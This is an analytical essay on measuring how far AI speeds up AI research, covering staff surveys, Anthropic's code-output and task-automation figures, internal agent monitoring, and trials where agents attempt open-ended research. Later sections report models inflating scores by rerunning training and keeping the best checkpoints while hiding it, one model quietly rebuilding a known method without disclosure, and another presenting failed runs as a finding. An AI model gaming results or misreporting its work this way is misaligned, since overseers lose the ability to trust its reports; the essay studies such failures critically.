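In November 2025, in a thread that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that Anthropic's self-reported gains from Opus 4.5 were inflated. If taken at face value, they meant that even aggressive scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid research automation, had underestimated progress. This argument has since weakened. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the doubling that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

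A better check is to compare the answers with an estimate that does not rely on people's impressions. Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output that the gain from coding agents alone was about 2.5 times in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the March poll's median of 4 by 1.49 gives a similar figure, 2.7. The agreement could be a coincidence, since Kwa left out AI's help with work other than coding and the periods differ slightly, but it suggests that the March respondents were exaggerating a real and fairly large gain.

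### Would managers give better answers?

METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers ahead of individual staff. These people are closer to decisions about whether AI spending is worthwhile, and METR thinks they might give more grounded and less biased answers. A manager can also compare a team's output this year with last year's, while an engineer mostly sees their own tasks.

This is plausible but untested. METR's survey included founders and managers, but its main questions were about the respondent's own work. In the 2025 trial, the outside economists and machine-learning experts were less accurate than the developers, so distance from the work does not by itself make people more accurate. Managers see results that those experts did not, but they may also rely on what their staff tell them or be impressed by the amount of code.

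On a podcast released in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at 15–20%, a lower figure than the company's staff gave. Part of the difference is that staff were estimating their own productivity. Under Greenblatt's formula, research moves 15–20% faster when labour is about 1.3 to 1.4 times as productive, but the staff who answered the Opus 4.6 survey that month gave a median of 2 times. Either the staff were too optimistic, Amodei was too cautious, or compute held the company back more than the formula assumes.

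A company could test METR's advice by asking managers and their staff the same questions about the same projects, then checking both sets of answers against a timed experiment on a sample of the work.

### What surveys can find that trials miss

Surveys can cover gains that a trial excludes. Respondents can count tedious tasks that they would have withheld from a trial, as well as work that they would never have started without AI. Brinsa reports that, in METR's interviews, one Anthropic researcher said staff used to skip some experiments that needed a day or two of coding, and now test far more ideas with AI. A trial that times a list of planned tasks would miss much of this benefit. People who supervise several agents at once may also find it easier to estimate the value of a month's work than the time each task took.

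Surveys can also identify remaining obstacles. Participants in the Opus 4.6 survey said that, with some guidance, the model sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day, but that it missed consequences the tests did not cover and had trouble revising its plans in response to new information. METR asked its respondents what permissions they gave to agents and how they reviewed the work. It also collected reports of AI systems taking harmful actions and trying to hide the evidence, but has not yet analysed all of this material.

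METR wants to ask the same people its questions again, and wants major AI companies to run a similar survey. Repeating the survey would help even if respondents overstate their gains, because the error cancels out in comparisons between years if they overstate by the same factor each time. METR could also check whether respondents' forecasts for March 2027 match what they report then.

Even accurate survey answers would cover only individual gains. METR notes that they leave out both changes in how a company organizes its work, and research that AI does on its own. The second omission matters more as agents need less supervision, because there may be no employee who counts that research as part of their own output.

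## Company records of code written and work led by AI

AI companies keep detailed records of their own work, including every change to their code and transcripts of what their agents did. These records cover work that agents do almost unsupervised, and they don't rely on anyone's memory. But they provide counts of lines of code and tasks, and estimating research output from those counts requires assumptions that are hard to check.

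### How much code, and who writes it

Two sets of figures from Anthropic appeared in 2026. The earlier set comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The later one comes from an October securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude wrote over 80% | Lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
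| September 2026 | Claude wrote over 90% | Code contributions |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines merged per person per day |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Code contributed per engineer per day |

Claude's share may not have risen as much as the first two rows suggest. When Anthropic published the 80% figure, its leaders were already saying that Claude wrote 90% or more of the code, but that count included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is also conservative, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated rather than written by people. If "code contributions" in September included scripts, the two figures are compatible with little or no change.

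The baseline for the eightfold increase is also unclear. Anthropic compares the second quarter with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024 but rose during 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline. Anthropic also attributes the increase to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few people who run many agents could raise that average a lot.

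Claude's share of the code can be checked against the growth in total volume. Suppose an engineer still writes as many lines by hand as in 2024, and Claude adds the rest. If the total is 8 times as large, Claude's share is 7/8, or about 88%. If the total is 45 times as large, its share is 44/45, or about 98%. Anthropic's "over 80%" and "over 90%" are consistent with these figures, but if the share were exactly 90% at 45 times the total, each engineer would have 4.5 times as many other lines as in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more, so most of those lines are probably also machine-generated. The share is now nearly useless for tracking further change, since a rise from 90% to 98% can mean five times as much total code.

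Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, rather than ten times. Its reason was that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Figures from outside Anthropic also suggest that the volume of code has become a poor guide to its value. GitHub, the website where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, though few people would say that the world is producing 14 times as much useful software.

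The jump from 8 to 45 times calls for caution because it is much larger than the earlier increases. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and then to 8 times. Those increases were by factors of 2.3 and 1.4, while the jump to 45 is by a factor of 5.6. Better models could explain a good part of it, but so could a change in what Anthropic counts. The earlier chart divides the code among everyone who contributed any in the previous twelve months. If the filing divides it among engineers only, the same amount of code gives a higher figure.

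### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Kwa's July 2026 estimate starts from the Cobb-Douglas formula. Under that formula, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

That formula assumes a particular relationship between code and the rest of research, such as thinking up experiments and explaining the results. Extra code might be useless without extra ideas to go with it, or plenty of one might make up for a lack of the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 in the first case, very large in the second, and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Nobody knows what σ is for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values.

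Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, M the growth in code output, U the researcher uplift and β the share of time that went to coding before AI. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

We know M is 8 but not g. For any σ, we can find the g that would lead people to produce eight times as much code, then use it to calculate the uplift. If σ is 2 and β is one half, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes 8 = g²/U. Solving them gives a g of about 4.8 and an uplift of about 2.9.

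| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is almost the same whether σ is 0.5 or 3, though researchers spend their time very differently. When σ is 0.5, other work becomes the bottleneck and takes up most of their time, so to produce eight times as much code, they must write 23 times as much per hour of coding as before. When σ is 3, they code nearly all day, and a speedup of 4.2 is enough to produce the same amount.

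This happens because two effects nearly cancel. The better code can replace other work, the more researchers gain from a given coding speedup, because they can move their time into coding. But if they are moving their time into coding, a smaller speedup is enough to explain the code we observe. Near σ = 1, the effects cancel exactly when M is e² (about 7.4), which is very close to the actual figure of 8.

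Kwa concludes that code output is a better basis for estimating researcher uplift than a direct measurement of coding speedup. The coding speedups in the table range from 4.2 to 23, so someone who knew the speedup but not σ would learn much less about the uplift. Code output also reflects how people have chosen to spend their time, and so how valuable they think more code is.

The eightfold increase also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which code and other work are useful only in a fixed ratio. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work and would have no use for more than twice the code. Values of σ slightly above zero are possible but strange. At 0.3, researchers would be coding 114 times faster and spending only 3.5% of their time on it.

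However, the cancellation doesn't hold for the third quarter. Putting 45 into the same equations gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and 12.2 if it is 2. A larger increase in code therefore makes the estimate higher but much less certain. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers spend their time, because they would spend about 4% of it coding in the lowest case and 96% in the highest.

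So far, the model treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up a throwaway script more than code that an expensive training run depends on. In another version of the model, Kwa assumes that when AI speeds up the writing of low-stakes code eightfold, it speeds up the writing of high-stakes code only twofold. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is in the middle of this range.

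### How the uplift could be below two

With β at one half, the basic formula gives an uplift below 2 if useful code has grown less than fourfold. For growth to be that low, more than half of the code that people now merge would have to be padding or otherwise worthless.

The result also depends on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. If coding took only a third of researchers' time before AI, eight times the code gives a factor of 2 (the cube root of 8), even if every line is as useful as before.

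AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa studied ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is longer for the same job by that factor, its useful output grew only about 4.4 times, and the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. The trial used much older models, so the 1.83 figure is weak evidence about Claude in 2026.

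Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the eightfold figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Output then more than tripled, although the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. This is a good argument as long as people still read the code. Kwa acknowledges that if coding becomes so fast that nobody has time to read the code, it could grow bloated even without a change in the model's style.

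Much of the new code might also be barely useful. Kwa gives the example of code that people write more than 20 times faster with AI but that is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. If the company would not have paid an engineer to spend four years on it, the work was worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

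Finally, people may spend more time on code than its value justifies, perhaps because directing agents is fun. Kwa's model estimates coding's contribution from the time people spend on it, so it would count this extra time as research output. He expects this error to grow as AI improves, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, finds a doubling of researcher output plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. Anthropic would then be producing about 2.5 times as much useful code, not 8 times, and the formula would give an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions who counts as a contributor. Kwa worries less about this because salespeople who start to write code would probably lower the average.

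Rush's assumptions are hard to rule out. The 1.5 is below the central estimate from the trial, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of its code is useful. But both calculations count only AI's help with code. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times faster, Rush's figures give about 1.8, which is not far below 2. The records make a substantial gain likely, but they don't show whether it was nearer to 1.8 or 2.8 in the second quarter.

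### Estimates from transcripts

Transcripts of people's conversations with AI cover many kinds of work besides code. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17% relies on them. Their calculation, as METR sets it out, resembles Kwa's. Saving 80% of the time makes work five times as fast, and this applies to 11% of tasks, so

productivity gain ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

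which is close to their published figure. Like the Cobb-Douglas formula, this allows people to do more of whatever AI has made quick. If they kept exactly the same mix of work, saving 80% of the time on 11% of it would make them about 10% more productive.

METR objects that a single entry in the standard US catalogue of occupations covers many different tasks, and this could make a large difference to the calculated saving. For example, before using Claude, someone might have spent ten hours a week writing memos and reports, with nine hours on documents that depended on knowing the people involved and one hour on summaries of written material. If Claude makes writing the summaries five times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the same work takes 9.2 hours, a true saving of 8%. But only the summaries appear in the transcripts, so the calculation applies their 80% saving to all ten hours.

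If every catalogue entry were like this one, the estimate for the whole economy would fall from about 17% to about 1%. The example is deliberately extreme, but transcripts alone can't show how far real work differs from it.

Estimates of time saved also have to allow for failed attempts. Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use Claude found that the success rate falls as tasks get longer in human working time. Suppose an attempt with Claude takes 20% of the time the job used to take, but a person has to redo the job by hand if Claude fails. If Claude succeeds 60% of the time, the average job takes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of its old time, a saving of 40% instead of 80%. Anthropic said the new data could be used to revise assessments of Claude's economic impact.

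AI companies' records of their own agents have the same weakness as the transcripts of METR's staff, because people choose which work to give to an agent. To avoid this, a company would need a list of everything its researchers do, including work they never give to an AI.

### The share of research that Claude leads

The standard catalogue is little help in making such a list. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offered a more detailed list of over 60 tasks, such as watching a training run and fixing problems as they arise. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The upper half of the scale is as follows:

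- Level 3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
- Level 4, "leads": AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
- Level 5, "autonomous": AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied this scale to the company's own work in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) and other outlets reported that Claude led 26% of AI research and development there in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it autonomously.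 "Led" therefore means that a person still requested and approved the work.

Anthropic produced the estimate in several steps:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of which are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part.
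4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

This list is much more detailed than Epoch's and comes from actual work rather than brainstorming. However, it describes what people did in July, when they already had capable agents, and it includes tasks that nobody would have attempted before. Claude is probably most likely to lead those tasks. Claude's share can therefore rise because staff have added new work for it, even if they do the old work as before.

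The percentage also depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose researchers perform 90 routine checks of training runs for every 10 decisions about what to research next, and Claude leads all the checks but none of the decisions. Claude then leads 90% of the tasks but only 50% of the categories. Its share of the total value could be even lower, because one bad decision can waste months of compute.

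Another reason for care is that the 26% includes only work where AI's role has passed from "collaborates" to "leads". If AI's role grows steadily in many tasks at once, they may all cross that threshold within a few months. The rise from under 1% to 26% could then look much more abrupt than the change in how people work. Another large rise could soon follow for the same reason, because Claude was collaborating on most of the remaining work.

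The 26% share also does not convert into a speedup. If it were a share of people's working time before AI, and the work Claude leads now took them no time, they would finish their tasks 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But they spend time supervising that work and save time on work where Claude only collaborates, so the true speedup could be lower or higher than 1.35.

### When Claude does the rating

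Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Having Claude do the rating makes it feasible to cover 15,000 tasks, but Claude also did much of the work being rated, and a model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own.

The rating also depends on what people and agents write down. Agents leave long logs, whereas a researcher may make the crucial decision in a conversation or on a walk. Claude would then have a detailed record of its own contribution and little record of the human one. The opposite error is also possible, since agents may do routine work that nobody documents. It is hard to say which error is larger.

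If the bias stays the same, the trend is more reliable than the level. But a newer Claude might judge the same work differently, so Anthropic would need each new judge to rate some old tasks as well. It could also ask staff to rate a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

Outside evaluators may be able to check Anthropic's measures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company released its methods for other developers to use, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly and to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. But the public may not see the evidence that evaluators see. METR examined internal data for its October assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence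 that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Since work at level 4 relies on human supervision, it also matters how closely people supervise it. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. According to IT之家, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. These systems look for dangerous actions and add to whatever checking staff do on their own projects, so the figures do not measure how carefully anyone examines Claude's research.

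Anthropic has also used Claude to judge whether coding sessions succeed. In *When AI builds itself*, a session counts as successful if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Some of that rise could come from people bringing Claude different tasks, or from users correcting it less because they have stopped checking closely.

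Anthropic also tested research judgement, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

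Because the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 others where the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't automatically favour AI. If both rates held for everyday work, over two thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be poor for Claude to make the better choice more than half the time. In early 2026, Claude was therefore more useful for catching researchers' mistakes than for choosing the next step itself.

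## Agents tested on open-ended research

Besides choosing good next steps, a researcher has to notice when a project is going badly, decide how much evidence is enough, and sometimes start again. Research benchmarks mostly don't test these skills. In 2026, several groups gave agents larger research projects, and in some cases people judged the results.

AI companies could already get human judgements by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, the company Sakana entered three papers by its AI Scientist system in a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence. Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference reviewed them again. AI-written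 papers are also cheap to produce, and nobody has to disclose the failures. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation:

1. The authors of a good paper that is not yet public write down its central question, without hinting at promising approaches.
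2. An agent gets the question, a budget and internet access, and writes its own paper.
3. The original authors review the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Each test takes experts days of work, so Kirgis and colleagues tried only two questions, both from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from the data it was built for.

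The agent for both questions was Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source agent software OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate computing credit. It could hand work to other copies of itself and get feedback from several AI reviewing tools.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. People stepped in only to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final draft. In a survey of Kirgis's coauthors before the experiment, nine of the 11 who answered the question thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

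The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the original authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the data-shift paper a 1. They liked the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. Each paper also had minor findings of interest. But they thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

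### Why the agents' papers failed

Both agents gave up on good ideas too early. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. After five hours it had basic positive results for the first, so it stopped exploring and ignored the other two. The data-shift agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left before its original deadline, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for did not exist, instead of trying a new approach. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

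A small test can easily miss a real effect. If a quick experiment has only a 30% chance of showing that a good idea works, an agent that drops every idea after one failed experiment will discard 70% of its good ideas. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so dropping ideas this way left them with the least interesting ones.

The agents received repeated warnings that their papers were weak. OpenClaw's reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of review. It also raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting some early drafts.

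If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts as a reward in training, and agents might improve quickly. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it with two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Some of the failures had little to do with research ideas. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they had been told to spend it and could check the balance at any time. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

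To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one properly. It also produced weak experiments and no new contribution.

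### How much two rejections can show

If the two outcomes were independent, an agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail on both questions 25% of the time. Before the experiment, Kirgis's coauthors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. If that were each paper's true chance, both would be rejected 49% of the time. We can therefore learn very little from the number of failures, but the reviews are more informative because neither paper came close to acceptance and both failed in similar ways.

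The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, which makes this possible bias less of a concern. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they released the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

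A more serious gap is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use all the resources they had, and that the reviewers complained about which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. This is a good argument against the idea that more time would have saved these two papers. But we still don't know how often a competent person would produce an acceptable paper in a week, and it may be rare. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing.

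### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI gave agents a narrower question with a numerical score. In its InnovationEval test, an agent has to invent a way to improve a language model through post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The standard for comparison is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

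On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training time and excluded gains that Sol had obtained improperly, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. The figure for Fable 5's method was 2% (Owen 2026, full version of the report), and Epoch concluded that the method did not improve performance.

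Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, and their reasoning shows that they knew the effect this would have. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing it "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training). Training results vary by chance, so if a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them at all, so Epoch's staff had to check everything themselves. Such checking would take up some of the time a company hoped to save by using the models.

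Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating in their agents' logs and found none. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference might come from the models, or from the tasks, since an agent with a numerical target has an obvious number to inflate. There were too few runs to tell which.

The 15% and 2% are also harsh measures of ability. Epoch picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and most people who try to invent a training method don't come up with anything as good. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same 3,000 hours and see how they did. The 2% may also understate what Fable 5's underlying model can do. Kirgis and colleagues say they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and those limits may have applied in Epoch's test too.

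### When the model already knows the answer

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch finished its report. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details, so the test could not measure whether they could invent something similar.

Models can reuse methods that people have already invented, which makes it hard to follow progress over time. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, but by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it never mentioned in its write-up. Epoch found out partly because the model had searched the starting code for that name. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that AI had become much better at inventing training methods in a few months. To avoid this, Epoch needs a new human invention for each generation of models, but then the scores of different generations come from different tasks. Shadow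 evaluations have the same problem once the original papers are public.

The newer models no longer had to come up with the idea, so Epoch's test became whether they could carry it out, and both fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. The older Fable 5 fell short even though Epoch had given it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and executing them remain bottlenecks.

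### Epoch's own work

Epoch also tested models on work that is less ambitious than inventing a method but that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would use to assess an employee's work, and a model's score is the percentage of these requirements it meets. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to give the task to the model.

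*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with 65% each. The models generally did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

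A month later Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that the two companies' best models were by then level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on Epoch's own tasks, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. There are only a few kinds of task, and Epoch's choice of tasks may explain some of the gap. Still, a company that chose between the models by their index scores could have missed a large difference in how useful they were.

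None of the six models in the November test met the standard for Epoch's staff on any task, though one met 82% of the requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 14% of the time, compared with about 1% if its chance of meeting each is 65%. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows why a model can improve a lot before people can stop checking its work.

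Epoch's rule also makes progress look slower in one respect. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the test will always consist of tasks they fail.

### Trials in which agents beat researchers

Agents have done far better when they could measure their own progress quickly. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

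The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a similar goal, in which people try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect, whose agents tried large numbers of training set-ups and beat the human result they were compared with. This is a stronger test than Anthropic's in one way, because people had already competed to find the easy improvements. But the organizers had fixed the goal and the rules, and the agents could try far more variations than a person.

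Anthropic's most ambitious trial was on the AI safety problem of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a version of this in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. They measure how well the weak model does by itself and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers, then score a method by how much of the gap between the two it closes. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has closed half the gap.

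Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97%. In an example where the gap runs from 60% to 80%, these results correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed all the experiments, while people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

The comparison is less even than it looks because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times the combined hours of two people working a normal week. But their computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, so a company could easily afford the extra hours. A bigger problem is that the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts to raise one score may find a method that works only in that setting, so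 people have to judge whether the result applies elsewhere.

Anthropic describes the project as open-ended research, whereas Kirgis and colleagues group it with tasks that a program can check. Both descriptions are fair. The agents could try any method, but unlike the agents with the unpublished papers, they always knew whether they were getting closer to the goal.

### Is judgement the bottleneck?

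Many people conclude that AI can now carry out research but lacks the judgement to direct it. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in choosing problems and knowing which results to trust and when to give up.

| Trial | Could the agent score its own progress? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Yes | 52 times as fast; a person needs 4–8 hours to reach 4 times |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Yes | Beat the human comparison |
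| Weak model supervising a stronger one | Yes | Closed 97% of the gap; people closed 23% |
| Inventing a training method | Yes | 15% and 2% of the human improvement |
| Epoch's own work | Mostly no | Best model met 82% of requirements; no task passed |
| Questions from unpublished papers | No, only AI reviews | The original authors rejected both papers |

Most of the table fits this account, but the training-method test doesn't, because the agents had a score to aim at and still did badly. One possible reason is the time and compute each attempt takes. An agent can time a piece of code in moments and try again, while a post-training run takes many hours of GPU time and gives a noisy result. If this is the explanation, agents are strong wherever feedback is fast and takes little compute, and a score alone is not enough. This is only a guess, because the trials differ in many other ways, including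 the models.

The distinction between judgement and execution is also hard to apply. Owen and Bye count the newer models' failure to reproduce SDPO as a problem with execution. But after a few negative experiments, Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work, when a good researcher would have suspected a mistake in the implementation. The agents in the shadow evaluations made much the same error when they rejected their ideas after small tests, and Kirgis and colleagues call that poor judgement. Astra's pilot experiment involved both kinds of problem, since Astra chose a bad setting and then did not investigate why so many runs came back empty.

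Kirgis's coauthors also disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became locked into an early belief or reasoned badly. These problems need different remedies. Agent software that forces a fresh start every day might stop an agent from sticking to a bad plan, but it wouldn't supply new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues tried requiring 48 hours of exploration before writing, but they allowed a reviewing agent to waive the rule, and the agents still settled on an approach too soon. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agent software after the pilot runs, and it made sweeping changes based on single examples.

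The evidence better supports the narrower claim that agents often fail to notice when a project has gone wrong. The claim fits the shadow evaluations, Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO and Astra's pilot experiment. It is also compatible with Claude's good results on Anthropic's next-step test, because Anthropic had already picked the moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. Claude only had to suggest something better, without having to notice that the project needed to change direction.

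Anthropic suggests that this weakness in research taste may not last, since models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and then became good at both. The score of Anthropic's leading model on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, but the average includes coding and data analysis, so the rise may not come from better judgement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more shadow evaluations with newer models, which would provide more direct evidence.

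### What weak judgement means for the speed of research

Research could become much faster even if agents' judgement stays poor. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If people set the direction, which is a small part of the work, and Claude does the rest, each person can direct much more research than before.

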